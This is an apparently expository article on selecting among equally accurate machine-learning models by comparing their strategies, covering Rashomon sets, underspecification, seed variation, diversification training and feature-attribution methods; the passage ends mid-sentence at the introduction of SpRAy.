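# Choosing between equally accurate models by comparing how they solve the task

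## Why equal test accuracy leaves the choice of model open

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers mostly judge a model by its test accuracy, which is the share of right answers it gives on data set aside before training. When they have several candidates, they pick the one with the highest accuracy.

Test accuracy can't decide between two models that score the same. They can reach that score in different ways, and one of those ways may stop working on data from another hospital, another camera or another kind of text. Some researchers therefore propose comparing how the candidates arrive at their answers, and using the result to decide which one a developer picks or a regulator approves. It is not yet clear whether such a comparison predicts behaviour on new data, or whether it does so better than testing each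 candidate on a little of that data.

### Shape or colour

Suppose a developer wants a model that sorts pictures of blocks into circles and squares. In the training pictures, every circle happens to be red and every square blue. Model A answers "circle" when the outline is round, while Model B does so when the block is red. The test set holds 200 more pictures from the same source, and both models get all 200 right.

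After release, the pictures come from a different supplier, and only 60% of them have colours that match the old pattern. Out of 1,000 new pictures, model A still gets all of them right, while model B gets 600 right.

A bigger test set from the old source would not have helped, because the two models give the same answer on every picture from that source. Ten labelled pictures from the new source would almost certainly be enough to tell them apart. Each has a 40% chance of showing the "wrong" colour, in which case A is right and B is wrong, so the probability that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%. Any method of comparing the models' internals should be judged against this simple test, and is most useful when the developer cannot get those labelled pictures before release.

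*In-distribution* (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from a different source. A model's *strategy* is the set of features and the computation it uses to get from input to answer, as distinct from its accuracy. A *shortcut*, such as colour for model B, is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, and that may stop predicting the answer elsewhere.

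*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut more strictly, as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on the entire training domain and has a shorter description. In one of its examples, the intended rule is to check whether two points in a network lie on the same loop, exactly half the loop apart. On the training networks, checking only whether the points are connected always gives the same answer, so a learner that favours the shortest fitting rule will learn that check instead. This definition explains why shortcuts are so easy to learn, but it is too narrow for general use, because real shortcuts often fit the training data imperfectly and are not always simpler than the intended rule.

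### From Breiman to underspecification

Statisticians knew before deep learning that different models can be about equally accurate. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. His example was a search for the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 combinations, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. The first and third of the three possible equations he wrote out share variable 8, and no other variable appears twice. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

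Breiman worried about explanation, because an analyst who reads the important variables off one equation would get a different list from another equally accurate one. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the analyst therefore cannot tell which model generated the data. As one remedy, Breiman suggested averaging over many competing models, which avoids choosing among them.

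Later work turned the effect into a definition. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one. A model $f$ belongs to it when

$$L(f) - L(f_{\text{best}}) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the average error on the data, $f_{\text{best}}$ is the model with the lowest error among those under consideration (for example, all decision trees of a certain depth), and $\epsilon$ is the margin. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as a typical margin. Models A and B both have zero error on the old pictures, so they belong to the set even at $\epsilon = 0$.

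The step from explanation to behaviour came with D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. *Underspecification* is the situation in which training and test data do not determine which of several strategies a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues apply the word to a whole training pipeline, including the optimiser and the rule for when to stop, and ask which models that pipeline could actually return. (A Rashomon set may contain models that no practical training run would ever find.)

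Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard textbook model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. The early data don't favour either forecast, so which one the fitting procedure produces depends on its arbitrary starting point.

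The same thing happened with full-sized networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on the pixelated ones. In a genomics example, 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure did about equally well on British test data but varied far more on people outside that group. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135.

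D'Amour and colleagues also separate underspecification from the older problem of misleading features that improve accuracy. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. Those marks help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the most accurate model on such data has to use them. A model that ignores the ink would score lower and might drop out of the Rashomon set, and choosing among equally accurate models can only help if a sensible model is among them.

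### One hundred runs of BERT

The clearest demonstration comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset, is a large collection of such pairs. For example, "You outwitted me" followed by "You have never outwitted me" is a contradiction.

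A model can do well on MNLI without using much grammar, because hypotheses that reuse the words of the premise tend to follow from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect models that rely on this pattern. HANS targets three rules of thumb, by which a premise entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken stretch of its words, or any complete grammatical unit inside it. In half of the test pairs, the rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", though every word of the second sentence is in the first.

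In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set (ID) | 83.6% | 84.8% |
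| HANS, word-overlap pairs where the rule fails | 5% | 55% |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| of these, passive sentences | 0% | 4% |

On MNLI, any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. But on HANS examples that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", one run never correctly classified the two sentences as differing in meaning, while another did so two thirds of the time.

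The top score of 55% understates how much better the best run did than guessing, which would score 50%. All 100 runs got 93–98% on the matching pairs where the rule gives the right answer, so the best run was right on roughly three quarters of the word-overlap pairs overall, and the worst on about half. No run got more than 4% of the passives right, so no choice among these 100 models would have fixed that failure.

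Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the same MNLI models fall into two groups, one sensitive to sentence structure and one that treats a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. This suggests that the spread reflects different strategies rather than just different amounts of luck.

Small differences in ID score don't settle the choice either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The top 15% of runs on the validation data did only 0.09% better than average on the test data. Most of the small difference between runs was noise, even with data from the same source.

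### Whether newer models still vary

Language models larger than BERT, which dates from 2018, and trained on more data vary somewhat less across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grow alike again late in training, while those of smaller ones never do. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found largely consistent training, with a few outliers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) re-randomised the top of two Qwen2.5 language models 80 times each and retrained them on the same mix of data. The copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that could handle multiple-choice questions and a group that could not, while all the copies with 1.5 billion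 parameters could.

An ordinary test would have exposed the failed Qwen copies, but variation that ID accuracy hides is harder to detect, and it still occurs. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a 2-billion-parameter speech transcription language model on audiobook recordings, using six seeds and starting every run from identical weights. On held-out audiobooks, the error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a set of recordings from a different source, they were spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the best audiobook score had the highest error rate. With an 8-billion-parameter version, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The narrower Common Voice spread is weak evidence that larger models vary less, because the larger model was run with only three seeds, and three runs will usually span a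 narrower range than six.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used many more runs and a much smaller model. They pretrained 278 transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, then trained each one on a new task using groups of cities from the same part of the world. Pretraining error differed by no more than 5% across the runs, but accuracy on groups that mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. In-distribution accuracy was correlated with generalisation (0.51), but most runs scored near the top on it whether or not they generalised. Of the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining error, only 2 were among the 15 that generalised well.

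The effect persists in models of up to 8 billion parameters. There is less evidence for larger models, because training the largest ones many times costs too much.

### Three different questions

To get from "these models work differently" to "this one is safer to deploy", we have to answer three separate questions.

Whether the two models differ in strategy depends on what they compute, and models can differ internally without any visible consequence. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes copies of a tiny language model, Pythia-14M, that followed much the same course in learning to resolve ambiguous words, although the components most responsible were in different layers from copy to copy. Whether that counts as a second strategy or the same one in another place depends on how finely one describes a computation. It is also possible to miss a real difference in strategy. Lee, Liu and colleagues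 (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to one also responds to the other, so inspecting it on such data can't show which of the two it represents. Finding out requires inputs that have one property without the other.

Which strategy is more sensible is a judgement about the task that can't be made from the models alone. If the developer had wanted the blocks sorted by colour, model B would be the sensible one, even with the same training pictures. The choice of strategy can also matter when it doesn't affect accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, yet on specially built sentences the correlation between their answers and the real share of women in each profession ranged from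 0.26 to 0.51. Many people would reject a more stereotyped model even if it made no more mistakes than the others.

Which model does better on new data depends on the data. Suppose the second supplier's photographs are so blurred that model A identifies the outline correctly only 70% of the time, while colour matches the label in 90% of them. Model B would then be 20 points more accurate, even though its strategy is no more sensible than before.

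A selection procedure based on strategy has to get through all three questions, and it does so in four steps:

1. **Produce candidates.** The developer trains several models and keeps those whose ID error falls within the chosen margin. Changing the seed is the simplest way to get variety, and other methods force the models to differ.
2. **Compare them.** The developer looks for differences in the input features the models rely on, in their internal activations or in the mechanisms that produce the answer.
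3. **Judge the strategies.** A person, or a rule fixed beforehand, says which one fits the task.
4. **Decide.** The developer deploys the preferred model, or a reviewer approves or rejects it. The benefit is the difference in accuracy on new data between this model and one drawn at random from the same candidates, set against what a few labelled examples from the new source would have achieved.

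## How a set of equally accurate but different models is produced

Comparing strategies is only useful if at least one candidate model has a sensible one. A developer can get candidates by retraining the same model many times, by listing every good model of a simple kind, or by changing the training to force the models to differ.

### Retraining with new seeds

*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to train a model from a new random starting point, discard it if its performance falls outside the chosen margin, and repeat until there are enough models. These models form an *empirical Rashomon set*, a sample from the full set, which is too large to list for a neural network. A developer can also vary settings such as the learning rate, or make variants of a trained network by randomly removing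 some of its neurons.

Retraining needs no new data and is sometimes enough to produce different models. The 100 BERT runs differed widely in how they handled word order. But retraining can also produce the same rule every time. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a network on 5 × 5 pixel images that two rules classify equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. The network learned the corner rule at every random restart.

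*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) reports the same result with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one of the four was enough to determine the label. Models trained in the ordinary way reached 99.8% accuracy on test collages where only the handwritten digit still matched the label, but about 50%, which is chance, where only one of the other pictures did. Handwritten digits are by far the easiest of the four to tell apart, and neural networks tend to learn the easiest feature that predicts the label. Retraining with new random seeds is therefore least useful when the shortcut is much easier to learn than the intended rule.

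### Listing every good decision tree

With simple models, a developer can do better than sampling. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about an input and gives an answer at the end of each path, which is a leaf. A sparse tree has few leaves. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, presented TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list the whole Rashomon set of such trees. It scores a tree $t$ by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf:

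$$\text{Obj}(t) = \frac{\text{errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{leaves}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The set contains every tree whose score is at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times the best score.

Checking every tree is infeasible, since even 20 yes/no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4. TreeFARMS instead finds the best tree first, which sets the threshold, and then grows trees one question at a time. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the lowest score that any completion could reach, assuming the unfinished parts make no errors. If that score is over the threshold, it discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

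Suppose there are 1,000 patients and $\lambda$ is 0.01, so the penalty for each leaf equals the penalty for ten errors. The best tree has five leaves and makes 100 errors, for a total penalty of 150. With $\epsilon$ at 3%, the threshold is 154.5. An unfinished tree that has six leaves and has already made 100 errors will have a penalty of at least 160 however it is completed, so the algorithm discards it. The algorithm can discard even more trees by counting unavoidable errors. If two patients have identical records but different diagnoses, every tree gets one of them wrong.

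The sets can still be huge. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, Xin and colleagues found 10¹² trees within 15% of the best score on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Such a set doesn't fit in memory, but their data structure lets users sample from it at random. Standard methods that build many trees, such as random forests, did not sample the set effectively.

There are fewer strategies than trees. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) note in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* that many trees divide the inputs in the same way and differ only in the order of their splits. They keep one tree per pattern of classifications. Anyone who does this to compare strategies has to check for duplicates on all possible inputs, because the shape model and the colour model would count as duplicates if they were compared only on the old pictures.

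Time and memory were the main obstacle, because TreeFARMS and a later exact algorithm, from *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), need amounts of both that grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gives up the guarantee of finding every tree. For each possible question, it completes both branches with a fast tree-building routine and drops the question if the completed tree exceeds the error budget. Otherwise, it searches each branch with the part of the budget that the other branch leaves over. When it finds a better subtree on one side, it increases the budget on the other. PRAXIS can miss a good tree if the fast routine completes one of its branches badly, but every tree it returns is within the budget.

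The table gives running time and peak memory for trees of depth 5 with a 3% margin. "Did not finish" means the algorithm exceeded 90 hours or 200 GB.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s, 130 MB | 7 s, 164 MB | 65 s, 3.7 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s, 292 MB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 553 s, 28 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s, 279 MB | 34 hours, 22 GB | did not finish |
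| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min, 22 GB | did not finish | did not finish |

On the 22 datasets where Heile and colleagues could compare PRAXIS with the exact answer, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. An earlier approximate method, RESPLIT, did much worse. On two of the largest problems, PRAXIS found more than a million trees that were better than RESPLIT's best.

For small decision trees on tabular data, finding the candidates is nearly a solved problem. If a sensible tree exists within the accuracy margin, it is almost certainly among them. No comparable method exists for networks that process images or text.

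### Penalising the first explanation

With neural networks, the alternative is to add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that a new model pays a price for resembling an earlier one. Ross and colleagues did this with *input gradients*, which measure how much the model's output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. Their loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

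The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the model should not react to part $d$ of example $n$ (such as a pixel), and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small.

An expert who knows the shortcut can mark it in $A$ directly. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure that they call "find-another-explanation":

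1. Train a model with no marks in $A$.
2. In each example, mark the parts with the largest gradients (often those at least 0.67 times as large as the biggest one).
3. Train a new model with the penalty on those parts.
4. Add the new model's marks to the old ones and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.
5. Give all the models to an expert, who picks one.

On the 5 × 5 images, the second model used the top-middle rule. The third had no rule left to use and did badly. Ross and colleagues also added a grey patch to images of handwritten digits. The patch's shade corresponded to the digit in training but was random in the test. The first model got 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test. After one repeat, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching a network trained without patches, but by the last repeat the models were partly using the patch again.

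A third experiment joined tumour measurements to flower measurements that also predicted the label. The later models had lower training accuracy but higher accuracy once the flower measurements were removed. A developer with a strict accuracy margin might have discarded these better models.

In all three experiments, the competing features are in different parts of the input. By contrast, the colour and outline of a block share many pixels, so a penalty on those pixels would probably interfere with both.

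### Training several models to be independent

Teney and colleagues train all the models at once and penalise each pair for having similar input gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the two models' gradients are at right angles, so that the small image change that most affects one model has no effect on the other. On its own, the penalty is too easy to satisfy, because an image has so many pixels that each model can react to a few that the others ignore. On the collages, the best score on each of the four tests averaged 63.0% with eight models trained this way, and only 71.9% with 1,024.

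The remedy is a second penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}} = \big\|\,\text{proj}(x, \nabla_x f(x)) - \nabla_x f(x)\,\big\|^2$$

The function $\text{proj}$ keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to changes found in real images. Teney and colleagues estimate these changes from unlabelled pictures. With both penalties, eight models averaged 76.2%. Training each model further on its own part of the image raised the average to 84.8%, compared with 85.5% for networks trained on labelled data from the tests. However, the unlabelled pictures included the test collages, so the method had already used images with the new combinations.

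They also tried Camelyon17, a benchmark for detecting tumours in tissue images, where the test images come from a hospital not in the training data. They kept an existing network fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at the new hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. The best of 12 models trained with both penalties reached 81.6%, but others did worse than ordinary training.

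A developer still has to find the best of the 12 models, and the one that did best at the validation hospital was typically not the best at the test hospital. Accuracy on a labeled sample of 1% of the test hospital's images (fewer than 1,000) had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest, so a developer who can get those labels has little reason to compare the models' strategies.

### Training models to disagree on new data

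DivDis, from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, uses unlabelled data from the new source more directly. It trains one network with several output heads, each of which gives its own answer. The loss is

$$\sum_i \text{Fit}_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} \text{MI}_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \text{Balance}_i$$

The first term makes every head fit the labelled training data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data:

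$$\text{MI}_{ij} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that always gives the opposite answer on new data still relies on the same feature. The third term keeps the proportions of each head's answers close to an expected value, which prevents any head from giving the same answer to everything.

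The developer then labels the few new examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets most of them right. Lee and colleagues mostly used two heads and 16 labels.

In one test, Waterbirds-CC, the training images show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. The score is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using the labels to choose between the two ordinary networks raised their score only to 36.0%, so the gain came from better candidates. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4%, while the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data reached 86.7%. On photographs of celebrities, DivDis reached only 55.0% for the worst group, while another method, JTT, reached 81.1% when its settings were tuned on labels for each group.

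Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing a head without any new labels, by looking at explanations. In one task, each input was a digit next to a vehicle, and the vehicle was the intended feature. A heat map for a single training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, which was enough to choose. This demonstration used an easy case, and the main results all depend on labels. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) keeps all the heads instead of choosing one, and gives more weight to those that fit a few labelled examples.

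### When forced diversity fails

The results depend heavily on which unlabelled data the developer has. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains models one after another and pushes each to disagree with the earlier ones on as many unlabelled examples as possible.

In the blocks example, suppose the first model has learned colour. If every unlabelled picture has the "wrong" colour, a shape model disagrees with the colour model on all of them, which is what D-BAT rewards. If half the pictures have the wrong colour, the two models agree half the time. That suits DivDis, but D-BAT now favours a model that reverses the colour rule over one that uses shape. If the colours all match the old pattern, neither method can separate the two features. Experiments on pairs of digits and vehicles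 showed the same behaviour, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the data moved away from a method's ideal mix. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut and has no labels can't measure the mix.

The type of network and its pretraining matter almost as much. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no choice was best on both datasets that Benoit and colleagues tried. Which network works better also depends on the unlabelled images. With one set of these images, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, an image network. With another set and the same training data, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and ResNet18 reached 77.0%.

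Producing more candidates did not help. On Waterbirds-CC, with the second-best network for each method, going from two models to five left D-BAT's best score at 57.1%, while that of DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. All these scores assume a perfect choice among the candidates, so no method of comparing strategies could have improved on them. Benoit and colleagues also proved that diversity alone does not guarantee a model that does better than chance. For any 1,000 unlabelled examples with two possible answers, there are 1,999 models that do no better than chance, even though any two of them agree on at most half the examples. Training is unlikely to produce such a set, but only because networks are already biased towards some features.

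### How close counts as equally accurate

The margin $\epsilon$ determines which candidates qualify, and it can be set as a percentage of a model's score or in percentage points of accuracy. In the example with 1,000 patients, a 3% margin on the tree's score allows 4.5 extra errors, or less than half a percentage point of accuracy. A margin of one percentage point would allow ten extra errors.

A wider margin lets in more strategies but lowers the average model's performance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, for large datasets and sufficiently small margins, the average member of the set performs almost as badly as the margin allows. A developer who allows a loss of one point and then chooses on other grounds should expect to lose about one point.

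The test set also limits how finely anyone can compare accuracies. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ test items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%. The difference between two such models tested on separate sets of that size has a standard error of 1.34 points.

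Testing both models on the same items is more precise, because only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, the first model alone is right on 35 and the second alone is right on 25. The first model then leads by one percentage point, with a standard error of about √60/1,000, or 0.77 points, and a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5 points. The data are compatible with no difference, but they don't show that the models are within one point of each other.

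Some researchers derive the margin from this uncertainty. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four networks on each of five kinds of medical image. They took the most accurate copy as the reference and counted another copy as equally accurate unless a statistical test at the 5% level found a difference in accuracy. Only two of the 1,000 models failed to qualify.

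That doesn't make the other 998 equally good. For one network on breast ultrasound images, accuracy varied by up to 16 points between copies that the test could not tell apart. A small test set makes almost any two models "indistinguishable", and some of those gaps may be real. Using the top scorer as the reference adds another distortion. If 50 models all had a true accuracy of 90% and made their errors independently, the luckiest would score about 92% on 1,000 items. (Real copies share many errors, which makes the effect smaller.)

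Sampling error can also exclude a model that belongs in the set. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) shows that a set estimated from a sample will contain the true set with high probability if the threshold is somewhat wider than the intended margin. A developer worried about losing the sensible model can therefore reduce this risk by starting with a generous margin and then testing the final candidates on more data. This matters most when the expected gain on new data is a point or two, and much less when it is as large as on Waterbirds-CC. If exactly one of two models is correct on 6% of items, as in the example above, measuring the gap in their accuracy to within half a point takes about 9,200 test items.

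## Comparing models by the input features they rely on

The most direct way to compare the strategies of models with about the same accuracy is to look at which parts of the input each one relies on. An *attribution* is a score for how much one part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, contributed to the model's output. If the blocks came as a table with one column for outline and one for colour, all of model A's attribution would be on outline and all of model B's on colour.

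### How to calculate attributions

LIME approximates the model near one input with a simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), partly to help people choose between classifiers. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear equation $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

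Here $f$ is the model, $z$ is an altered copy of the original input $x$, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that is larger for copies closer to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the equation $g$ simple. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output. The attribution for feature $j$ is

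$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is any set of features that excludes $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula averages the effect of revealing feature $j$ over every possible order of revealing the features. For a linear model with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, it reduces to $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average, as long as the calculation fills in unknown features independently of the known ones.

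Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real one. It adds up each feature's effect along the way:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The value of $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points.

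### From single inputs to whole models

All three methods explain one prediction at a time. To describe a whole model, analysts usually average the attributions over many inputs. They often take absolute values first, because positive and negative attributions cancel. In a linear model, for example, each feature's signed SHAP values average to zero over the data used to compute the feature averages.

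Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two models' attributions order the features, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. With 20 features, swapping the two most important ones still leaves a correlation of 0.998, while shuffling a dozen irrelevant ones can lower it a lot. A top-*k* overlap avoids this by counting only the *k* largest attributions. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that counts a feature as shared only if its attribution also has the same sign in both explanations.

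These measures show whether two models differ, but not which one is more sensible. For that, an expert can mark the region $M$ of each image that ought to matter, and the developer can calculate the share of the attribution $a$ that falls inside it:

$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} |a_p|}{\sum_{p} |a_p|}$$

A model with 80% of its attribution on the animal looks more sensible than one with 10%. A mask can't separate the shortcut from the intended feature when both occupy the same pixels, as a block's colour and outline partly do.

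### Two features that always match

Suppose a dataset has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 1 or −1. The correct answer is always $x_1$, but in the training data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Three models give the same outputs whenever the two features are equal. The table shows their attributions for the input (1, 1), and what happens if $x_2$ becomes random on new data.

| Model | Attributions | Accuracy if $x_2$ becomes random |
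|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 100% |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 50% |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 75%, with a coin toss when the output is 0 |

SHAP gives these attributions if both features average zero and it fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions with a baseline of zero. Both methods can tell the models apart because they run the models on inputs that never occur in the data, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = -1$ or $x_2 = 0$.

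SHAP can also fill in an unknown feature with the value that usually goes with the known ones. Knowing either feature then reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets all the credit, and on average each gets half. All three models have attributions of (0.5, 0.5) and the comparison misses the shortcut, so whether it finds a difference depends on how SHAP fills in unknown features.

If a developer can create the input (1, −1), a simpler test is to run the models on it and compare their outputs, which are 1, −1 and 0. Attributions are more useful when there are hundreds of features and the developer doesn't know which ones to separate.

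### The horse and the source tag

The best-known case of two image classifiers with different strategies comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an older method that classifies an image using statistics about its small patches. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison.

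Both papers use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is how much neuron $i$ in the previous layer contributed to neuron $j$. The resulting pixel scores form a heatmap and add up to the model's output.

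On certain horse photographs, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" output weakened greatly and the network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmaps showed what to edit, but the edits are stronger evidence because they change the suspected cause and measure the effect.

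The two models recognised horses about equally well. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was about 80% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 82% for the network. Across all 20 kinds of object, however, the network averaged about 72% and the classifier about 60%, so a developer would have picked the network without looking at any heatmaps.

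Looking through heatmaps one by one is slow, and averaging them would hide a strategy that a model uses on only a fifth of the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps:

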